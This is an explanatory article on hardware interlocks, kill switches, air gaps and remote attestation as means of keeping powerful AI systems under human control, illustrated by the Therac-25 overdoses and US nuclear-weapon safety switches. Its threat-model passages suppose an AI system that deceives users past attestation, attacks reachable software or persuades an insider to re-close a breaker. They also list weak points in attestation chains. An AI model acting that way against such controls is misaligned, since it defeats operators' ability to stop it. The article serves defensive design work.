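# Physical interlocks and attestation chains as ways to keep humans in control of powerful AI systems

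## What physical interlocks and attestation chains are

Physical interlocks and attestation chains are safeguards that help people keep control of a machine. A physical interlock is a mechanical or hard-wired device that prevents a dangerous state whatever the software does. An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its hardware and the software it is running, which someone else can check. An attestation chain is the sequence of keys, firmware and checks that must all be sound for that statement to be true. Interlocks come from machine safety and attestation from computer security, and both now appear in proposals for controlling powerful AI systems.

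An operator who has to stop or confine an AI system needs a way to do so that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that the equivalent for AI is more an aspiration than a reality. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, tells Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial, because somebody can unplug a cable. Both can be right, because unplugging a cable works when the operator knows which one to unplug, but the same AI software can run on thousands of chips in several buildings, some of which may belong to a company other than its developer.

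The whole kill path therefore matters, meaning the route from a person's decision to stop a machine to the moment it stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written amid a debate over laws to require such switches, lists what someone on that path has to find out: where the trouble is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Even a working switch is useless if nobody on the night shift knows whom to call. The mechanism may disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a broader cut interrupts service for more uninvolved users.

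### Interlocks, stop buttons, breakers and air gaps

Most people encounter an interlock in the door of a microwave oven. It cuts off the microwaves when the door opens, without the cook having to decide anything. The US federal regulation *Microwave ovens*, published in the eCFR, requires at least two interlocks in every oven. At least one must be out of reach of fingers and of any straight object ten centimetres long, and no failure of a single component may disable them all. A monitoring circuit checks one or both of the required interlocks and, if a monitored one fails, disables the oven until somebody repairs it. Engineers call this design fail-closed because the machine stops when the safeguard itself breaks.

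An emergency stop, such as the red button at the foot of an escalator, requires a person to act. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for these devices, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop override every other function of the machine, and that it hold until someone deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine. The design must also let people press the button without first weighing the consequences, which is much harder to achieve for a computing centre that thousands of customers depend on than for an escalator. The standard allows emergency stops only as a complement to other safeguards.

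Leuze's *E-Stop*, a page from a maker of industrial sensors, distinguishes the emergency stop, which halts dangerous movement, from the emergency off, which shuts down the flow of energy. Control electronics can perform an emergency stop while the motor's drive stays live. A hard-wired power cut-off, such as the main switch in a household fuse box, interrupts the current itself without relying on software. Similarly, an instruction to an AI computing cluster to end a job depends on the cluster's software working as intended, while opening a circuit breaker cuts the power regardless of what the software does. Any of these devices can also cause a false trip, which is an unneeded stop.

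An air gap confines a machine without shutting it down. The machine has no network connection to the outside. A home computer that has never been online and receives files only on a memory stick is air-gapped. Specialists have argued over the exact wording. Josefowitz, in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (2022), replies to a proposal to add wireless links to a standard definition that mentioned only physical ones. Under every version of the definition, people still have to carry data across the gap, and each transfer creates an opening. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists manual updates as one reason air gaps are disappearing, because administrators must fetch and install every patch by hand and may grow lax about it.

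### Signed boot and attestation, step by step

Nobody can tell by looking at a server which programs it is running, and a program that an attacker controls will report whatever the attacker likes. Attestation is a way around this problem. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, gave a general account of attestation in January 2023. The process begins in firmware, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as software that controls a device's hardware at a low level and stays in memory when the power is off. Firmware runs first when a machine starts, so whoever controls it can interfere with everything that starts later.

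Every check on a piece of software needs another component to perform it, so the chain of checks has to start with a component that nothing else checks. This component is called the root of trust, and every later check depends on it being correct. It is typically a small program that the manufacturer stores in read-only memory, where later software cannot alter it. The people who rely on the machine have to take the manufacturer's word that this program is correct.

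Signed firmware is low-level software that the hardware accepts only if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. The manufacturer signs each approved version with a private key that it keeps secret, and builds the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, into the hardware. At power-on, the boot code checks the next program's signature and starts the program only if the signature is valid. That program then checks the next one in the same way.

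To measure a program is to compute its hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes. Birkholz and colleagues describe a machine with three layers: boot code in read-only memory, a bootloader, and the operating system's kernel. The boot code measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel before starting that, so no layer measures itself. The boot code also signs its record of the bootloader, or stores it where the bootloader cannot reach, because a corrupt bootloader could otherwise alter the record.

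The device then has to report these values to somebody, and it could resend an old, favourable report instead of a current one. To prevent this, the party requesting the report sends a nonce, an unpredictable number, which the device signs together with its measurements. A matching nonce shows that the device signed after the request, but not that the measurements are recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may take its measurements at start-up and sign them much later, and that its state can change the moment after it signs.

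Finally, a verifier, usually a server run by the manufacturer, the customer or an auditor, checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, which are hashes of software known to be good. The verifier passes its result to the relying party, the person or system that uses it to make a decision. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to getting and using a passport. The traveller is the device, the agency that examines the birth certificate and issues the passport is the verifier, and the immigration desk is the relying party.

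Signed boot and attestation are easy to confuse because both involve signatures and start-up code. Signed boot prevents code from starting if it fails a signature check, without necessarily alerting anyone outside the machine. Attestation reports what code is running but doesn't block it. A machine that only measures its code will therefore start an altered kernel, and a verifier detects the change when it compares the hashes. Server engineers draw much the same distinction between "secured boot" and "measured boot", which many machines combine. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* sets out to clarify the two terms.

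Signed boot can also become less secure over time, because a program's signature stays valid even if researchers find a dangerous flaw in the program years later. The remedy is revocation, which means withdrawing trust from a key or a signed program. Revocation protects only the machines that receive the update containing it.

### What a switch can do and what a report can do

A person who switches off a machine can hear its fans run down, but the switch proves nothing to someone far away. A regulator abroad who receives a photograph of an open breaker does not know which machines were on that circuit, whether somebody later closed the breaker, or whether a copy of the model is running in another building. Vermeer makes a related point to Hall, which is that defenders can isolate a system as long as they know where it is, but that doing so globally would be close to impossible.

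Attestation has the opposite strengths to an interlock. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) writes that processors, AI chips and network chips can already prove to a third party that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed-off part of the chip, extends this proof to the code inside. Aarne proposes combining these features with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls in a system that covers a whole data centre. A developer could then show that a given model runs with given safeguards, ideally without revealing the model. Governments that do not trust each other could use this kind of proof to verify an agreement, which a switch would not let them do.

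An attestation stops nothing unless something acts on it. Birkholz and colleagues describe several arrangements for this. The controller of a chemical plant can accept commands only from devices with a satisfactory attestation. A manufacturer can keep an AI model encrypted on a customer's device and release the key only after the device has attested. A watchdog timer in protected hardware can force a reboot if fresh, favourable results stop arriving. Nitzberg's suggestion has the same structure as the watchdog, since a data-centre chip would stop working without a keep-alive message. In all these designs the attestation chain becomes part of the kill path, which can cause false trips because a healthy machine may stop if the verifier is unreachable.

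Attestation also can't show what a program will do, and this limit matters more for AI than for routers. A hash only identifies the program. If an auditor has approved a file of model weights, attestation can establish that the machine loaded that file, but every measurement will still match if the model turns out to deceive its users.

### Three adversaries and four yardsticks

An outsider has no legitimate access and must get in, physically or over a network. A breaker in a locked room can't be operated over a network unless someone has fitted it with a remote control. An attestation chain gives an outsider more points to attack, because a flaw in any one of its programs may be enough to compromise it.

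An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it or is deceived or coerced into doing so. An insider who maintains a switch can disable it, and one responsible for pressing it can refuse. Attestation is also vulnerable, because somebody has to put the signing keys into the chips, and an attacker who obtains those keys can forge attestations. Birkholz and colleagues note that encrypting a key on its way through the factory only moves the problem, because the encrypting key also needs protection, and that some manufacturers ultimately rely on locked doors and limited access. The cryptography therefore depends on the same sort of physical security as the breaker.

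The newest adversary is the AI system itself, which starts inside the machine. It may attack software it can reach, as an outsider would, or persuade an insider to help. Designers of attestation have long had to assume that the program being measured is hostile, so they isolate it from the code that measures it. That isolation depends on the hardware and software that enforce it. An AI system cannot itself close an open breaker that has no electronic control, but it may persuade someone to close it.

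Interlocks and attestation chains can be compared on four measures, including attack surface and insider risk. A safeguard's attack surface is every point where an adversary could interfere with it. For a breaker, this is the handle, the wiring and the room. For an attestation chain, it includes every program and key in the chain, the factory, and the verifier's list of reference values, since an attacker who can edit that list can make bad software pass as good. Insider risk is how much harm one person with legitimate access can do alone.

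Usability covers whether people keep the safeguard in working order and use it in time. Vermeer tells Hall that companies would have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage. The record of compromise covers past failures, including what broke, what access was needed to break it, what followed, and how people repaired it. A short record may mean only that few people looked for failures or reported them. Security researchers hunt for firmware flaws and publish them, but a factory has little reason to announce that a stop button jammed.

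### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an attestation depends on eight links: the manufacturer's signing key, the key inside the device, the boot code, the bootloader, the kernel, the code that compiles the report, the verifier's reference values, and the rule by which the relying party acts on the result. Assume for illustration that each link has a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is broken is then 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. To bring that down to 1%, engineers would have to cut each link's chance of being broken to about an eighth of what it was. Someone must still find and exploit a broken link to produce a false report. But a flaw in the manufacturer's key or boot code affects every device of that type at once, while a stuck switch affects only one machine.

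If either of two switches can stop the machine, and each fails 1% of the time, both fail together 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), provided the failures are independent. That independence is doubtful. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen warn that common cause failures, which are several failures with one shared cause, can defeat redundancy.

Letters to manufacturers collected in FDA's *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector* describe two accidents, neither involving an attacker, that defeated a microwave oven's interlocks. In one oven, a connector came off its terminal and welded itself to the next one. The current then bypassed every interlock, and the oven ran with its door open. The manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the agency concluded that the case was isolated, but it still urged the industry to cover such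 connectors and anchor the wires. In the other case, a laboratory worker used a household oven to heat corrosive chemicals. The vapours ruined both interlock switches and the monitor that should have disabled the oven when they failed, and the worker was exposed to high levels of microwaves. The agency advised manufacturers to warn users, and to shield and vent any oven meant for such work.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, gives a simple way to put shared causes into the sum in its risk-assessment handbook. The beta-factor model splits a component's total failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a part βQ in which a shared cause takes out the whole group. For two switches, the chance that both fail is then approximately

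βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and a tenth of failures sharing a cause (β = 0.1), this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times the figure for independent failures. Almost all of it comes from the shared term. A third switch of the same kind would only lower the total to about 0.10%, so the money is better spent on making the second switch different from the first.

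The value of one tenth is an assumption, and the nuclear industry's measurements are lower. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, estimate from US plant data for 1997–2015 that about 2% of failure events in pairs of components disabled both. The corresponding figure from 1980–1995 data was 4.7%. Used as β in the formula, these figures give about 0.03% and 0.06%, which is still three to six times the result for independent failures. The data come from plant equipment under strict maintenance, and analysts had to judge which failures shared a cause, so the figures indicate only the rough size of β. They also describe accidents, so they don't account for an insider with access to both switches, who is also a shared cause.

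False trips favor the opposite design. Suppose each switch fails 1% of the time when needed and also has a 1% chance of stopping the machine for no reason. If failures are independent, the common arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | No stop when needed | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1% | 1% |
| Two switches, either one stops the machine | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two switches, both must act | 1.99% | 0.01% |
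| Three switches, any two must act | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The same arithmetic applies to people. If two officers must both act to stop a machine, a needless stop requires two mistakes at once, so its probability falls from 1% to 0.01%. The chance of no stop when one is needed rises to about 2%, because either officer's absence or hesitation can prevent it. Requiring two votes out of three keeps both probabilities at 0.03% if failures are independent, or about 0.12% if a tenth of them share a cause. A two-person rule prevents a single malicious insider from shutting the machine down, but it also lets a single insider keep it running by refusing to act.

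## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware that kept the beam off when the machine was in a dangerous state. The manufacturer left most of that job to software on the Therac-25, so the same program set up the machine and checked the set-up. One programming mistake could both cause an overdose and disable the safeguard against it, which is an extreme case of a common cause failure.

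No official body investigated the accidents as a series. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators. They had no access to the manufacturer's records of how it developed the software, so they inferred most of that history.

### From hardware interlocks to software checks

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electron beam over the treatment area. For deeper ones, the electrons hit a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. Its third position held a mirror and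 a lamp, which staff used to aim the machine while the beam was off. The main danger was an electron beam running at the current used for X-ray treatment with no target or filter in its way.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, and the French firm CGR had based the Therac-20 on an older machine that hospitals already used without a computer, and had added one only for convenience. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other unsafe states. AECL designed the Therac-25 on its own, for computer control from the start, and chose to leave out some of this hardware. Three small switches still sensed the turntable's position, but they sent their signals to the computer, and its software controlled whether the beam could start. One programmer wrote the software over several years, with very little documentation.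 Hospitals installed eleven of the machines.

### Six overdoses and two known faults

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it. The patients below received their doses over small areas, and the figures are estimates that Leveson and Turner collected from physicists and AECL staff.

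| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Surgery, scarring and minor disability |
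| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

The first Tyler accident began with a typing error. The operator entered "x" for X-rays, the treatment she gave most often, when this patient needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within about eight seconds. The machine needed those eight seconds to set several magnets. The program was supposed to check for edits during that time, but it stopped checking after the first magnet, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays. A second task running at the same time read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. Programmers call this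 a race condition because the result depends on the timing of two tasks. The screen showed the prescription as verified even though the beam settings and turntable position did not match.

Leveson and Turner report that the machine took about 0.3 seconds to shut itself off, because the software waited for three high readings in a row. By then the patient had received a massive dose. The radiation had saturated the gauges that measured it, so the display showed only 6 of the 202 requested units delivered. The operator saw an apparent underdose and pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

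AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the fault. After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the sequence with the operator and found that the fault depended on how fast the operator edited. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will.

A different fault caused the 1987 Yakima accident. While the machine was being readied, the program ran the same routine hundreds of times and added one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment, with the turntable still in the aiming position. The full beam hit the mirror and scattered onto the patient.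 AECL corrected the fault by making the program store a fixed non-zero number on each pass instead of adding one.

Nobody has established which faults caused the first three accidents. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the counter fault had probably also caused the earlier Hamilton overdose.

### The same fault behind an interlock

The Therac-20 contained the editing fault too. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy school at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the centre's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and found that the same bug caused these failures when users made particular sequences of edits. Leveson and Turner explain that the bug was merely a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the machine's protective circuits kept the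 beam from turning on.

The same error led to blown fuses on a machine with independent hardware interlocks and to two deaths on a machine without them. Few accidents allow a comparison this close to a controlled experiment. It covers only the editing fault, and the two models differed in other ways, but Borger's tests leave little doubt that the interlocks made the difference.

The interlocks also hid the bug, because nobody had much reason to look for a programming error when a fuse blew. AECL reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. Leveson (2017) argues in the retrospective *The Therac-25* that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because its safety depends on the machine it controls. Software's clean record with an interlock in place is therefore poor evidence for removing the interlock.

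### A safety analysis without the software

AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. The analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and the probability of it selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the analysis justified neither number, and that both apparently covered only hardware failures.

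No realistic amount of testing could have supported such figures. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below one per 900 hours (by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of hours).

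AECL's safety figures also delayed the discovery of the faults. After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected a turntable switch, so it changed how the computer read the switches. It then told hospitals that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Three months later, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn. The staff trusted AECL's figure and looked for other causes, even X-raying the patient's heating pad. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the burn.

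In a retrospective, Leveson rejects such probabilities for software altogether, arguing that anyone who knew enough about a flaw to calculate its probability would know enough to fix it. The same objection applies to calculations that assign each link in an attestation chain a 99% chance of being sound. They can help to compare designs, but they can't establish that a given chain is safe. Leveson prefers the model of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which requires verifiable evidence. Before the programme began in 1963, the navy lost a submarine every three years on average. As of 2017, it had lost no submarine that was in the programme. Other things also changed over those decades, so the programme may not explain all of the improvement.

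### Alarms that operators learned to dismiss

Many of the machine's error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that a therapist at one clinic saw an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a minor fault the machine paused, and the operator could resume with a single key up to five times before the machine required a full reset. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. She had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

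The operators were reasonable to press the proceed key, given what they knew. Almost every earlier stop had been harmless, and the displays at Hamilton and Tyler indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. At Hamilton the operator restarted the treatment four times, each time after the machine reported that it had delivered no dose. The international standard for emergency stops forbids a reset that restarts the machine, but the Therac-25's proceed key reset and restarted it with one press. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment. AECL instead cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

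AECL also weakened the check on what operators typed. When operators complained that data entry took too long, it let them copy values across with the return key. Even so, Leveson and Turner call the interface a side issue. The Tyler accident partly supports them, since the first dose arrived before any message appeared, but a clear warning could have prevented the second dose.

### Twenty months to a shutdown

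In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended adding a device, independent of the computer, to verify the turntable's position. Canada's regulator and the clinic's lawyer later asked for the same thing. AECL did not install one, and four of the six accidents followed. The device could have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose if it had been wired to block the beam. It might not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, where the turntable was in the position the operator had selected but the beam current was wrong, so an independent safeguard also has to measure the right quantity. The Vancouver clinic had added its own interlock to check the electron gun's current, and AECL called that interlock redundant.

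AECL's first remedy after the Tyler accidents was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. In May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a repair plan, which AECL was still revising when the second Yakima accident happened. AECL's quality assurance manager said the planned changes would have prevented that accident, but AECL had not yet installed them. In February 1987 US and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine.

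More than twenty months had passed since the first overdose. Most of the delay in shutting the machines down came from poor communication between people. US law did not yet require hospitals to report accidents, and a study by Congress's auditors found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. According to the physicist at Tyler, AECL said after the first accident there that it knew of no other overexposures, although it had investigated the one at Hamilton months earlier.

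The final plan of July 1987 contained these repairs, among others:

| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| The beam stopped only after three high readings | A hardware circuit stops it after one, independently of the software |
| Only the computer tracked the turntable | A separate sensor shows operators its position, and the beam cannot start in the aiming position or between positions |
| The X-ray beam could fire without its target and filter | An interlock tied to the beam's bending magnet ensures that both are in place |
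| One key resumed treatment after a dose fault | The treatment ends and the operator re-enters every setting |
| Error messages were numbers | Messages explain the fault |

In the version that AECL described in 1986, the hardware circuit took its signal from the same radiation gauges as the software. The circuit did not depend on the program, but a gauge failure could still have affected both. AECL later made ten more hardware changes. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, another sidebar to the 1993 article, a consultant had inspected the code that controlled the beam's spreading and energy and found no error, but could not be highly confident in it. AECL therefore gave both functions interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

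### How far the case supports an independent stop

A hardware circuit that is independent of the software responds to a dangerous pulse of radiation whatever caused it, so it also protects patients from bugs that nobody has found. Miller wrote in 1987 that the FDA could not be certain that every software problem was gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophe. A breaker outside an AI cluster has the same advantage over a software stop command. But harm from an AI system can't be measured as simply as excess radiation, which a gauge can detect in a single pulse, so a person may have to decide when to open the breaker.

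Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any one cause. Besides the missing interlocks, they list poor software engineering, unrealistic risk assessments and AECL's lack of a procedure for following up reports. Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta hospital, called AECL after the first overdose to ask whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. A thorough inquiry at that point might have spared the other five patients, even without new hardware.

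The Therac-25 accidents are also unusual among software accidents because the machine's known faults were coding errors. Leveson writes that nearly all such accidents come from flawed requirements, where the software did what its designers specified but the specification was wrong. An interlock built to the same specification would fail too. Interlocks can also miss errors made before the machine receives its instructions. IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes patients who received double the intended dose for months because of an error in entering data for their treatment plans. The Therac-20's circuits would probably not have tripped, since a machine can deliver the wrong dose with all its parts in the right place.

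Nobody was trying to make the Therac-25 fail, so the case provides no evidence about sabotage. Its two known faults occurred only with unlucky timing, and the machine at Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there. An attacker who knew of such a fault could trigger it deliberately, and could also attack the interlock itself, as intruders later did with the safety controllers of an industrial plant.

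## Safety switches, coded locks and the two-person rule on nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons have to guard against crashes and fires, and also against people who might set a weapon off on purpose. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence also needs its weapons to work at the moment its leader orders their use. The makers of the Therac-25 never faced that demand, since a radiotherapy machine that won't start delays a treatment. Sandia National Laboratories, the US laboratory that did much of this safety work, introduces a documentary it made in *Always/Never*, whose title is the usual name for the combined requirement. The weapons must always work if called upon, and must never detonate because of an accident, an equipment failure, a human mistake or malice.

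Preventing accidental explosions can conflict with making sure a weapon fires when ordered, as Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The final switch*. Each extra switch in the firing circuit makes an accidental explosion less likely but adds a part that can stick when the order is genuine. A weapon that fails to fire is equivalent to a false trip on a machine, and an accidental explosion to a stop that fails. On many machines a false trip does little harm, so designers can accept many of them, but military commanders could not. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes a Sandia study of February 1959, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, that called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". In the same month General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US nuclear bomber force, asked for "a point of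 balance" between safety and quick reaction.

Early bombs largely avoided the conflict. Crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the explosives and combined them shortly before use, sometimes in flight. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate in detonation safety, because no complete weapon existed until the parts were combined. Assembly was too slow once planners began to fear a surprise attack, so from the late 1950s the United States deployed "sealed-pit" weapons, which were always fully assembled. In August 1958 an officer told President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the probability of one exploding by accident "approaches zero".

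### Two bombs at Goldsboro

At about half past midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961), the crew of a refuelling tanker had noticed a leak in the bomber's right wing, which then lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot lost control while preparing to land. Five of the eight crew survived, and they reported that both bombs were still aboard and every arming switch was on "safe" when they bailed out.

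The fall from the aircraft triggered most of the steps that armed and fired the Mark 39 bomb. As the bomb left the aircraft, arming rods pulled out of its casing and started a generator, a battery and a timer. A pressure switch responded to the change in altitude, the timer set off a second, high-voltage battery, and the impact with the ground sent the firing signal. Two safeguards were supposed to require a human decision. Pins held the arming rods in place until the crew pulled a lanyard in the cockpit, and an arm/safe switch inside the bomb stayed on "safe" until the crew sent it an electrical signal.

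When the aircraft broke up, the twisting metal pulled the lanyards as the crew would have. Bickelman examined the two bombs and found the following.

| Device | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped after 12–15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
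| Arm/safe switch | On "safe" | Dial on "arm", but the contacts had never closed |

Weapon 1 landed upright with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute in the trees. It had gone through its whole normal sequence, except that the arm/safe switch stayed on "safe". A high-voltage switch further along also stayed on "safe", but it was not an independent safeguard because it took its power through the arm/safe switch.

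Weapon 2 hit the ground in free fall and buried itself. The reading on its arm/safe switch alarmed the people who dug it up, but the laboratory examination found that impact damage had caused the reading. The bomb could not have exploded whatever the switch's position, because its timer had not finished and its main battery had not fired.

Accounts still differ on whether the conventional explosives in Weapon 2 went off. A 1987 Sandia review, quoted by Wellerstein, says they did. Investigators at the site also suspected this when they saw a crater nine feet wide. But they then found the bomb's parts together at the bottom of the hole, and Bickelman concluded that the explosives had not gone off. His account is the better evidence because he took part in the examination. The bomb's fusion stage is still underground, and the government bought an easement that forbids digging there.

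### Parker Jones and the last switch

*Brush with Catastrophe?* quotes the physicist Ralph Lapp, who brought the accident to public attention by claiming that five of a bomb's six interlocks had failed. In 1969 Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, wrote a secret review of Lapp's account. He corrected several errors, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed about the danger. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), Jones found that three of four safety devices had failed, and that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had gone further in a private meeting in 1963, saying that a nuclear explosion had been averted by "the failure of two wires to cross".

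Official accounts are more divided than these quotations suggest. Bickelman wrote in 1961 that the safety features of both bombs behaved normally, and he called the arm/safe switch the primary safing device, so on his account the main safeguard worked. In Sandia's internal film, which Wellerstein transcribes in part, an engineer says that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that all but one switch operated. Dietrich Schroeer of the University of North Carolina doubted that either bomb could have gone off by accident.

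Most of the devices were built to respond to a fall from an aircraft, so the bomb's fall triggered them. Only the pins and the arm/safe switch depended on a human decision, and the aircraft's break-up defeated the pins. The bomb therefore never had four independent safeguards against this kind of accident, and Jones's count of three failures in four makes the event sound more like bad luck than it was.

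Another engineer in the film says that switches of the same type as the last one had operated inadvertently in some thirty incidents. They ran on the same low voltage as the aircraft's ordinary electrical supply, and Jones thought it credible that a short circuit during a break-up could have armed the bomb. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but they are hard to reconcile with a probability that approaches zero.

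Before the crash, Sandia already had a new arm/safe switch that would keep the low-voltage battery from starting while set to "safe". It would also make the pins and lanyards unnecessary, but technicians had not yet fitted it to these two bombs. Sandia's analysts urged the air force to speed up the work. A few weeks later another B-52 crashed, near Yuba City, California, carrying bombs with the new switches. The low-voltage batteries in one bomb started anyway. The Defense Atomic Support Agency concluded that a shorted cable had probably let current bypass the switch.

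### Strong links, weak links and an isolated region

Plummer and Greenwood trace the weakness of the early designs to untested assumptions. Engineers assumed that a short circuit would disable the bomb, and that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit. They built fault trees and elaborate computer models on these assumptions. Later tests showed that burnt wiring and circuit boards behave unpredictably and can pass current towards the firing circuit. Like AECL's safety figures for the Therac-25, the calculations rested on premises that nobody had shown to be true.

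From the late 1960s, Sandia worked on designs that would be safe without a precise forecast of the accident. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) sets out the principles. The parts essential to a nuclear explosion sit in an isolated region, behind a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. Energy is meant to enter only through strong links, mechanical switches that can withstand shock, vibration and fire. A strong link opens the path only after it receives a particular complex pattern of signals, which sparks and short circuits are extremely unlikely to produce. Most types lock if the pattern is wrong.

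A hot enough fire would eventually destroy the barrier too, so designers make at least one essential part, called a weak link, fail first. This can be a capacitor that stores the firing energy and is made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. By the time the fire breaches the barrier, the weapon can no longer work. The design fails closed and relies on a melting point instead of a monitoring circuit.

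Weapons generally have two strong links of different types, each with its own pattern, so that a single cause is less likely to defeat both. Making a second switch different from the first guards against common cause failures in the same way. Plummer and Greenwood admit that designers did not always have room to give each strong link its own weak link. In 1998 the oldest weapons in the US stockpile still had no strong links of this kind.

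Donnell gives the official targets. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons that just meet the first target, the combined risk is about one in 100,000 over their lifetime (10,000 × 10⁻⁹). Spread over 30 years, this is roughly one in three million a year, which meets a late-1960s standard of one in a million a year for the whole arsenal.

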